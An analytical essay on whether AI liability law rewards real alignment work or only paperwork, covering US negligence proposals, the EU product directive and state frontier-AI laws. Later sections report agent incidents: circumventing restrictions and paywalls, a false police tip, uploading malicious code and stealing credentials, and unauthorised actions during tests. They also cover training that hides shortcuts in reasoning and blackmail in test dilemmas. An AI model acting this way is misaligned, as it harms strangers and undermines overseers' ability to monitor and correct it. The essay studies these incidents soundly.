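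Ball's examples show that innovation and limited liability often go together, but not how much the limits contributed or how they affected safety. His criticism of the courts is more relevant to the choice between safety work and records. He compares tort litigation to a casino, in which a few lucky people win large sums. If awards depend mostly on luck, a company can do little to lower them by improving its product. In a reply to readers on Hyperdimensional, he added that liability isn't supposed to be a tool for radically changing how companies behave.

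Ball prefers contracts that AI systems negotiate for the developer and its business customers. The developer might promise generous compensation to a florist that uses an agent for routine tasks, but accept much less of the risk when the customer is a hospital. In return for taking part, the developer would be immune from tort claims. Developers would also have to publish basic information about each model's training, reliability and test results.

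These contracts would reward safety work if the negotiators could measure how often a model fails, because a safer model would be cheaper to guarantee. If the negotiators had to rely on the developer's published description, they might reward a better description. People who never signed a contract, such as a pedestrian or the victim of a scam, would have the least protection. Ball suggests that the contracts could include compensation for them, but they would have no say in the terms.

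Ball accepts that his system wouldn't cover catastrophes, but he thinks liability does little to prevent them either, since managers tend to put aside risks that are so extreme and hard to calculate. The $200 billion example supports the same conclusion, though Ramakrishnan attributes it to how little the company can lose rather than to how managers think.

### Treating the model's behaviour as evidence

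Ramakrishnan wants to keep the negligence rule but make it harder for a developer to win by producing paperwork. Under his malfunction doctrine, a plaintiff who proved that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take her case to the jury without any other evidence of carelessness. If a chatbot agreed with a psychotic man's delusion that his mother was plotting to kill him, and he killed her, the family wouldn't need an engineer to explain which test the developer had skipped. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

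Courts already reason this way about some accidents. If a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that someone inside was careless. Ramakrishnan suggests that judges could decide whether an AI malfunctioned by asking whether its behaviour would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a human did it, or whether it violated a clear expectation of safety.

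The doctrine would help plaintiffs who can't find an expert. Few people outside the labs understand frontier models well enough to testify. Many of those people used to work at a lab, and may still own its shares or depend on it for access to models. Claims would also be easier to win, which would raise settlements and give developers more to gain from preventing the behaviour.

But the doctrine only gets the plaintiff to the jury and doesn't decide the case. The developer can still present its test results and sign-offs, which become more useful if it has to prove reasonable care. It could also try to lower users' expectations with disclaimers, or train the model to avoid only behaviour that looks outrageous in a transcript. Judges could make these records less useful by requiring evidence about the particular failure, such as how the model had performed in long conversations with delusional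 users.

Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, shows how close the two sides are on this point. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities to do it. Under the bill, the victims would have to show that the theft would be a tort if a human had committed it, and that neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. The model's developer would then have to pay.

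Both proposals therefore start from what the model did, but under Weil's the developer can't avoid liability by proving that it was careful. This makes a file of safety tests much less useful as a defense. A developer could still publish a list of everything its agent might do wrong and argue that the user should have foreseen the theft. Courts would have to decide whether a general warning makes a particular crime foreseeable, much as they decide whether a warning label on a saw excuses a missing guard.

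### Charging more for failing to look

The malfunction doctrine does little about a lab that would rather not know about a danger. To address this, Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider damages beyond compensation when a developer injures someone and had failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. Another version would apply to a developer that hadn't hired competent, independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk regularly.

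The extra damages might have to be large. In the earlier example of a hidden fault that engineers could only half repair, testing cost the developer $3.6 million in total and not testing cost $1 million. Testing would become cheaper only if a court ordered an untested developer to pay more than 3.6 times the harm. The multiple is high because victims of the untested model had only a 10% chance of winning, and a developer pays extra damages only when it loses.

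A company could formally satisfy the rule by hiring friendly evaluators, giving them a week with the model and limiting them to questions the company could already answer. It could disclose an incident in language too vague to warn anyone. To reward real investigation, a court would have to ask who chose the tests, how much access the evaluators had and what the company did with their findings. Evaluators who find something serious also create evidence for future plaintiffs, so companies would still have some reason to keep the evaluations shallow.

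Ramakrishnan also suggests making directors and officers personally liable if a developer causes a catastrophe without having hired independent investigators. This would partly address the judgment-proof problem, because executives would have their own money at stake even after the company had lost everything. They couldn't pay for a $200 billion disaster, but the threat might make them take the risk more seriously. Ramakrishnan would consider similar penalties for a developer that failed to use a safeguard that a comparable company already used and that might have prevented the catastrophe. A lab could respond by installing a weak version of its rival's safeguard, so the court would have to check whether the two worked equally well.

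Even so, Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully overcome the incentive to avoid looking for risks. He wants the law to require frontier developers to investigate their risks, and to give independent experts the power to check the quality of those investigations before anyone is hurt.

### Safe harbours that depend on an audit

Some states already offer safe harbours to companies sued over data breaches, and Ball describes two ways to offer them to AI developers. A public or private regulator could set technical standards, and the developers it supervised would receive complete protection from liability or firm limits on it. Alternatively, the industry or a standards body could define best practices, and developers that followed them would be protected. Under this arrangement, a start-up with a better idea could ignore the best practices and rely on insurance.

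Tying protection from liability to an outside audit could make compliance harder to fake. An auditor can run new tests on a model, interview engineers and check whether an earlier warning led to a fix. But the company would usually choose and pay the auditor, who might check only that a safety policy exists, as a judge might under Ohio's data-breach law.

Even when an audit is honest, a company with complete protection from liability gains nothing in court by becoming safer than the standard requires. The problem is worse for AI because a standard written for this year's models may miss the main dangers of next year's. Weil therefore opposes modeling AI liability on the American system for nuclear power, which caps what operators owe. He argues that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe.

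Partial protection seems better suited to AI. If passing an audit exempted a company only from punitive damages, the company would still have to compensate its victims, so it would still have a reason to prevent harm. It would also have less to fear from documenting a failed test. A legislature could withdraw the exemption from any company that hid results from its auditor or ignored a serious finding. To keep the exemption, a company would then need evidence that it had fixed serious problems, as well as an audit certificate.

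### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) comes closer to strict liability than most American law. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and the manufacturer must pay for harm from a defect even if it was careful. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They exclude free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

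The victim still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. But once she has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* calls this the directive's most significant innovation. American plaintiffs have had a broad right to discovery for decades, while in much of Europe victims had little access to a company's files.

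Several presumptions also help the victim. The court presumes a defect if the company refuses to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The last presumption resembles Ramakrishnan's doctrine. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the injury. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

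These rules reward safety work more than American negligence law does, because proof of careful procedures doesn't excuse a defective product. Documentation still matters, since warnings and instructions affect how much safety the public is entitled to expect. A company also has to disclose only the evidence it has, so it may gain some protection from never running a test, though it gains little from hiding a bad result.

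The directive deals less well with dangers that nobody understands yet. In most member states, a company can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The company's own ignorance isn't enough, so it has a reason to keep up with published research. But this defence could cover some of the failures that Weil most wants developers to pay for.

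The directive also does not cover purely financial losses. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses, and JPMorgan leaves such losses with the customer. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier, but the European Commission withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the parliament is divided over whether to bring AI liability rules back.

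### American laws on frontier AI

The new American state laws mostly regulate what developers publish and report. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The last column gives an easy way to comply with little safety work.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirements | Complying on paper |
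|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Write a framework too vague to break |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Interpret "critical" narrowly |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Hire an auditor who reads policies but doesn't test models |
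| SAFE AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft | Accept government evaluators inside the company, pay for models' unintended actions against third parties | Give evaluators only what they ask for |

California and New York enforce these duties with fines, which don't compensate victims. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is small for the developers subject to the main duties, since they have more than $500 million in annual revenue. On their own, these laws therefore push labs more directly to keep records than to make their models safer.

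The two laws could still make tort suits reward safety work more. Ramakrishnan notes that both require protocols against models acting on their own in ways that would be serious crimes if a human did them. If a lab publishes such a protocol and then ignores it, a victim can use it to show what the lab thought necessary. Mandatory incident reports make it harder to keep a known danger out of the record, and whistleblower protection helps staff reveal that a lab isn't following its policy. But a lab that keeps modest promises may fare better in court than one that falls short of ambitious ones.

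Another California law, Assembly Bill 316, stops defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. It doesn't change what the victim has to prove, so a developer in a negligence case can still rely on evidence that it took reasonable care.

Illinois went further by requiring audits. Their value will depend on whether auditors can examine models and insist on answers, which nobody will know before 2028. The law could also change negligence cases in other states, because a plaintiff could ask why a lab ignored a problem its Illinois auditor found.

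The SAFE AI Act would combine inspection with liability. Evaluators working inside a company could see whether a test had led to a repair, and the company would have to pay if its model harmed outsiders in a way it hadn't intended. That is closer to Weil's approach than to a disclosure law, although a company with too few assets could still leave victims unpaid. The draft had only one Republican backer in early December, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

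## Which alignment work liability would reward

Even if courts gave no credit for paperwork, some alignment work would reduce a lab's liability much more than the rest. A lab can expect fewer lawsuits if it trains its chatbot to stop encouraging suicide. Research on whether future models will hide their aims might prevent far more harm but barely change what the lab expects to pay in damages.

An investment in alignment is most likely to pay for itself through lower liability when five conditions hold:

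1. Courts compensate the harm that the work prevents.
2. The victim can trace that harm to the developer.
3. The damages are small enough for the developer to pay.
4. The developer can show a court that it took the precaution.
5. The company that paid for the work keeps the benefit.

How much of the harm a company pays for depends on how much of it courts compensate, how much of that victims can trace to the company, and how much of the resulting debt the company can pay. In a hypothetical case, $2 million of training would prevent $10 million of harm. If courts compensate half of that harm, victims can trace half of what courts compensate, and the company can pay half of what it then owes, the three shares multiply and the training saves the company only $1.25 million. The company wouldn't spend $2 million to save that amount.

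Proof matters most under negligence, where a precaution that jurors can see also helps the company defend itself over the accidents that still happen.

Some harms fail to meet these conditions whatever engineers do. Weil accepts that AI-generated misinformation and election interference are unlikely to lead to liability claims (*The limits of liability*, 2024). If a leading lab publishes details of how it trained a model, weaker rivals may catch up, and the leaders may then take less care. Weil thinks it would be neither fair nor practical to make the lab that published the details pay for the resulting harm. Many governments are also immune from suits over their own use of AI, and a foreign developer may ignore a judgment if it has few assets where the victim lives.

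### How seven kinds of work compare

The ratings below are rough judgements that assume American negligence law. For tests, logs and research, the first three conditions depend on the fault the work is meant to find.

| Work | Harm compensable | Traceable | Payable | Provable in court | Benefit stays with the lab | Likely reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training against flattery and encouragement of self-harm | Yes, for deaths and injuries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | High |
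| Misuse safeguards | Often | Sometimes | Not for the worst attacks | Yes | Mostly | Medium |
| Stopping agents' unauthorised actions | Sometimes | If someone keeps logs | Usually | Yes | Mostly | Medium |
| Logging and incident detection | Depends on the fault | Logs make tracing easier | Depends on the fault | Yes | Mostly | Mixed |
| Pre-release evaluations | Depends on the fault | Depends on the fault | Depends on the fault | Yes | Partly | Medium for known faults, low for new ones |
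| Interpretability | Depends on the fault | Depends on the fault | Depends on the fault | Rarely | Partly | Low |
| Research on deception and on supervising more capable systems | In principle | Uncertain | Not for catastrophes | Rarely | No | Very low |

Training a chatbot not to encourage self-harm does well on every condition. Courts recognise a family's loss when someone dies, and the chat history identifies the product. A large developer can afford the damages for one death. Its engineers can send the same messages to the retrained model and show the jury how the answers changed.

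Liability gives labs less reason to reduce milder flattery, because courts rarely compensate people for distress or for money lost on a bad idea that a chatbot praised. Trout argues that competition already leads labs to reduce mistakes that customers dislike, such as invented facts. But many customers enjoy flattery, as OpenAI learned when it tried to remove GPT-4o. Liability therefore adds most to labs' incentives where users like the behaviour that harms them.

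Misuse safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and adding filters that block harmful answers. A developer can show that these safeguards work by paying testers to attack the model and counting how often the attacks succeed. Tracing harm to a particular model is harder, since criminals have no reason to tell victims which model they used. Liability also adds the least reward for safeguards against the worst misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, because the damages could far exceed the developer's assets.

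Labs work on these dangers anyway. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses biological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over the model. Labs therefore seem to have other reasons, including regulation and their own fear of a disaster. A low rating in the table means that liability adds little to those reasons, but labs may still do the work.

### A false tip to the police

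AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can harm people who never chose to use them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of misbehaviour by its Claude models. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

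On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them, and the form went to the Philadelphia police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The police would have had little to sue over, because the site's records listed the tip as spam and it never reached the police. If detectives had pursued an innocent man because of it, he might have suffered badly, but this tip did no damage that a court would compensate. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, almost 12 weeks later. Without that disclosure, probably nobody would have traced the form to an AI company.

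The other conditions were easier to meet. Any damages would have been small, and a developer can easily show a court that it has disconnected its tests from the internet. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic also said it was changing Claude's training. Expected damages seem too small to explain these steps. Bad publicity, government attention and concern about what a more capable model might do are more likely reasons. Anthropic had briefed the White House on the cases involving government agencies.

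Plaintiffs could still use the disclosure against Anthropic, as they have used OpenAI's account of the update that made its model flatter users. Anthropic attributed most of the misbehaviour to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Someone later harmed by this behaviour could cite the disclosure to show that the company knew about it.

Victims of some agent incidents have more to claim. The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out* describes an incident in which Claude uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public library of software. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the code within about an hour. The code stole a security company's credentials, which the model used to reach more systems.

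That company could presumably show what it spent on investigating and repairing the damage. But it might not be able to recover the money, because negligence law restricts claims for purely financial loss. A claim for interfering with property, such as by scratching someone's car, might avoid that restriction. But such claims usually require intent, and courts haven't settled whose intent counts when a model acts on its own.

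Victims may also have to work out whom to sue. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran on Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards for general releases were off. Anthropic could blame the test set-up, and a victim could reply that a well-aligned model wouldn't have attacked strangers.

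Liability should reward alignment work on agents more as businesses give agents control over payments, machinery and medical records. Mistakes in these areas will more often cause losses that courts compensate, and victims will more often know whose agent was responsible. For now, liability gives labs little reason to stop agents from wasting strangers' time or getting around paywalls.

### Logs can raise the bill they help to reduce

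A developer can't stop an agent's misbehaviour without detecting it. After the first incidents, Anthropic built a system that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Building such a system is safety work even if it never comes up in court.

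Old logs can also reveal harm that nobody had connected to the company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of the model's actions. In August, while preparing records for METR, an outside evaluator, it noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, and only then found the fourth case, from January 2026.

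Anthropic then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no other case as severe. The company told the affected organisations about all four incidents, which helped them but also gave them the information they would need to bring a claim.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab's agents do $5 million of harm a year and victims trace 20% of it to the lab. The lab pays in full for the harm traced to it, which comes to $1 million. Better logs would let engineers stop some incidents early, cutting the harm to $3 million. But if the logs also let victims trace 80% of the remaining harm, the lab pays $2.4 million. Before counting the cost of the logs, society gains $2 million a year, while the lab loses $1.4 million.

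The lab wouldn't necessarily lose in practice, because it could keep the logs and not disclose the harm, though discovery might later expose both the harm and the lab's silence. Logs add less legal risk for chatbot companies, since users often have their own copies of the conversations. The problem is worst for agents that act on strangers' systems, where the company's record may be the only evidence linking the model to the damage. A legal duty to keep logs and notify victims would help by removing the advantage that poor records give a lab in court.

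### Why tests pay better than research

Liability rewards a pre-release evaluation most when it tests for a fault that has already hurt someone. After the Raine suit, a developer that doesn't test its chatbot in long conversations about suicide will struggle to explain the omission to a jury. The test is easy to describe and relates to a product the developer is about to sell. Liability does less to encourage new kinds of evaluation, because searching for a fault that no plaintiff has identified may produce only evidence against the developer.

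Liability is less likely to reward interpretability research, because a court has no obvious way to decide how much of it a lab should have done. The field is also young, so a jury would have little established practice to compare a lab with. Trout dates serious work on tracing the circuits inside neural networks to about 2020, and the science of controlling useful but untrustworthy models to the past few years.

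Liability would reward interpretability research more if it produced a tool that engineers used before each release. If a tool reliably revealed that a model recognised a user's distress but ignored it, a developer could show a court that it had used the tool, found the fault and retrained the model. A plaintiff could also ask why another developer hadn't used it. Liability would then encourage developers to adopt the tool, after someone had paid for years of uncertain research.

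Liability would do the least to reward research on deception and on how people can supervise systems more capable than they are. This research mainly aims to prevent disasters that haven't happened, and a company bankrupted by a disaster can't pay for all the harm. It might also reduce smaller harms, such as an agent falsely reporting that it finished a job. Liability could support work on those harms, especially if business customers lost money and had contracts that let them recover it.

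As evidence that labs neglect catastrophic risks, Trout cites reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and that OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. When the question's examples included more everyday problems, such as biased decisions, about as many wanted safety research to have more priority, but fewer chose "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. The difference in answers is only weak evidence for this, and researchers may favour more research of most kinds.

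### Research that rivals can use for free

Liability makes a company pay for harm it does to strangers, but doesn't compensate it for helping its rivals. In *The limits of liability*, Weil treats these as separate problems. Alignment research is a public good, meaning that one lab can use an idea without leaving less of it for others, and that it is hard to keep others from using it. Markets usually produce too little of such goods.

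Suppose five labs each expect to pay for all the harm their models cause. A $30 million research project would find a training method that cut each lab's expected damages by $10 million. The project would save the labs $50 million in total, so it is worth doing. But a lab that paid for it alone would spend $30 million to save $10 million, so no lab funds it. Raising liability further wouldn't be a sensible solution, because each lab already pays for all the harm it causes.

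A lab would have reason to fund an $8 million project, since its own savings would cover the cost even if rivals used the method too. But each lab might still wait for another to pay. The gap is therefore widest for expensive, uncertain research whose results apply to everyone's models, such as much of the work on deception and supervision.

Negligence law gives a lab that discovers a better alignment method a reason to keep it secret. Once the method is public, a plaintiff can argue that any lab that doesn't use it is careless, including the one that discovered it. This pressure helps good methods spread after they are published, but if the lab keeps its method secret, other labs' users stay at risk.

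Weil suggests prizes, other public subsidies and continued support from philanthropists. Trout proposes that labs share an insurer that covers catastrophes. If the five labs in the example funded the project through that insurer, each would pay $6 million and save $10 million. Trout thinks such an insurer might support research on controlling untrustworthy agents, tests for dangerous capabilities and possibly interpretability. He doesn't expect it to fund speculative new ways of building AI unrelated to the models it insures.

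Labs do give some alignment research away. Anthropic published the experiments on ethical training described below, including how the researchers made the training data, so its competitors can copy the method. A company may do this to recruit researchers, improve its reputation or reduce risks that worry its staff. Those motives may not lead companies to fund all the research worth doing, and liability does little to strengthen them.

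### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview by Filan, Weil explains his proposal for risks too large for any company to pay for. If a model does limited harm in a way that could have gone much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster that didn't happen. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces them. A few hundred become ill and sue.

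Ordinary damages would cover the victims' injuries. Punitive damages would reflect the chance of a much worse failure that the developer should have estimated when it released the system. Suppose it should have estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, roughly the value Filan says American regulators use, those deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, so the expected loss would be $1 billion. If the developer could expect ten smaller accidents of this kind, each would carry $100 million in punitive damages.

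The developer would then have a reason to reduce the risk before the catastrophe, while it could still pay. In principle, the prospect of punitive damages could be enough to make it careful, so it might never pay anything. Weil would use ordinary damages for any harm that a company could insure. He put the current limit of insurance policies at about $10 billion, but would use a higher limit for a company that could show it had more coverage.

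Jurors would have to estimate a probability that experts disagree about enormously. In the example, lowering the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million would reduce the expected loss from $1 billion to $10 million. Weil replies that jurors needn't be accurate, as long as their mistakes don't consistently favour one side. He adds that regulators would need to know both how large the risk was and what to do about it, whereas liability leaves the choice of precautions to the labs.

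The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a more mechanical rule, which would leave juries less discretion. Punitive damages would rise with the number of items a case meets on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil considers the formula arbitrary because it gives each item equal weight, and thinks jurors would still have to argue about borderline cases, such as whether a system was improving itself.

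American law is also a long way from allowing this. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their size relative to ordinary damages. Polinsky and Shavell argued long ago that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability, but courts haven't adopted their approach. Weil therefore thinks a state legislature is more likely than a court to make the change.

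### If companies remove only the warnings

Weil worries that companies would eliminate the small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. The developer of the clinical-trial system could train it never to deceive patients, but it might still deceive people in other situations. The lawsuits would stop, and people would lose an early sign that something was wrong with the model.

In a written reply to a reader, Weil said that punitive damages should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated. A court would estimate how much the most cost-effective way to further reduce the small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If a measure that halved the small harm also halved the catastrophic risk, the court would award the full amount. If it cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, a fifth as much, the punitive damages in the example would fall from $100 million to $20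 million per accident, and there would be none if the two risks were unrelated.

This stops punitive damages from pushing companies towards repairs that only hide the problem, but it doesn't always push them to correct the underlying fault. When a cheap, narrow repair can prevent the small accidents but does little to reduce the catastrophic risk, the punitive damages fall. The company makes the repair, owes little, and has no new reason to deal with the catastrophic risk. Weil's rule works best when the only good way to prevent the small accidents is to correct the underlying fault.

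The proposal also depends on small accidents happening, or at least on companies expecting them. Filan suggested that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that some systems would try something terrible and fail, and that others would have narrow goals and not mind getting caught. But he accepts that if companies expect few such warnings for some kinds of catastrophe, liability won't deter them enough and other policies will be needed.

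### Does fixing one behaviour fix others?

How closely small and large risks rise and fall together is partly an engineering question, and some experiments bear on it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them.

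Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas reduced its rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also discussed its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without making the model much better in general.

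Another kind of training used conversations in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These looked much less like the test, where the AI itself had to act, but they improved the test score as much as the largest set of dilemmas resembling the test, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The benefit was also broader, as the model trained on them did better in a broad alignment assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories of AI systems behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

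A lawsuit concerns a particular transcript and a particular injury, so the developer knows which behavior to fix. The easiest response to present to a jury may be to train the model on similar conversations and show that its answers improved. The experiments suggest that this training can leave related faults in place. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

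Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only other released model with that training, and it later sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. One incident can't show that broader training would have prevented the tip.

Liability doesn't necessarily favour the narrow repair. The advice conversations took much less training data, so even a company that cared only about money might choose them. The company also can't know what the next plaintiff will complain about. OpenAI faces suits over suicides, a murder and a schedule for coming off seizure medicine, and training that improved the model's judgement in all such cases would be more valuable than a separate repair for each. A company has most reason to choose the narrow repair when it has a single trial to win, or when the court looks only at conversations like the victim's.

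Google found a related danger in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which engineers often read to check how the model reached its result. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the written reasoning became a less reliable guide to what the model was doing. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

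Lawsuits could tempt a company to do on purpose what Google did by accident. Before Claude uploaded the malicious code, it wrote that doing so would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A plaintiff's lawyer would want a jury to see that passage. A company could avoid creating such records by training its models not to write them. It would then have fewer embarrassing passages to hand over, but its engineers would lose warnings they could have used.

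The findings from Google and from Kutasov and colleagues show that a visible improvement can hide a remaining fault. Neither group studied how companies react to lawsuits, so the findings don't show that liability leads labs to choose such improvements. Kutasov's team worked with older models and fictional dilemmas, and it looked for broader training without a court requiring it. Google's penalty was a mistake, and nobody has shown that a lab's lawyers asked for anything similar.

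Researchers could test the repairs companies made after lawsuits, such as OpenAI's retraining of ChatGPT in October 2025. Outside evaluators with access to the versions from before and after a repair could compare them on harms that no family had sued over, such as encouraging a user to cut off friends or hide a dangerous mistake at work. Before giving a developer credit for a repair, courts could ask for similar comparisons on conversations that its engineers hadn't seen during training.
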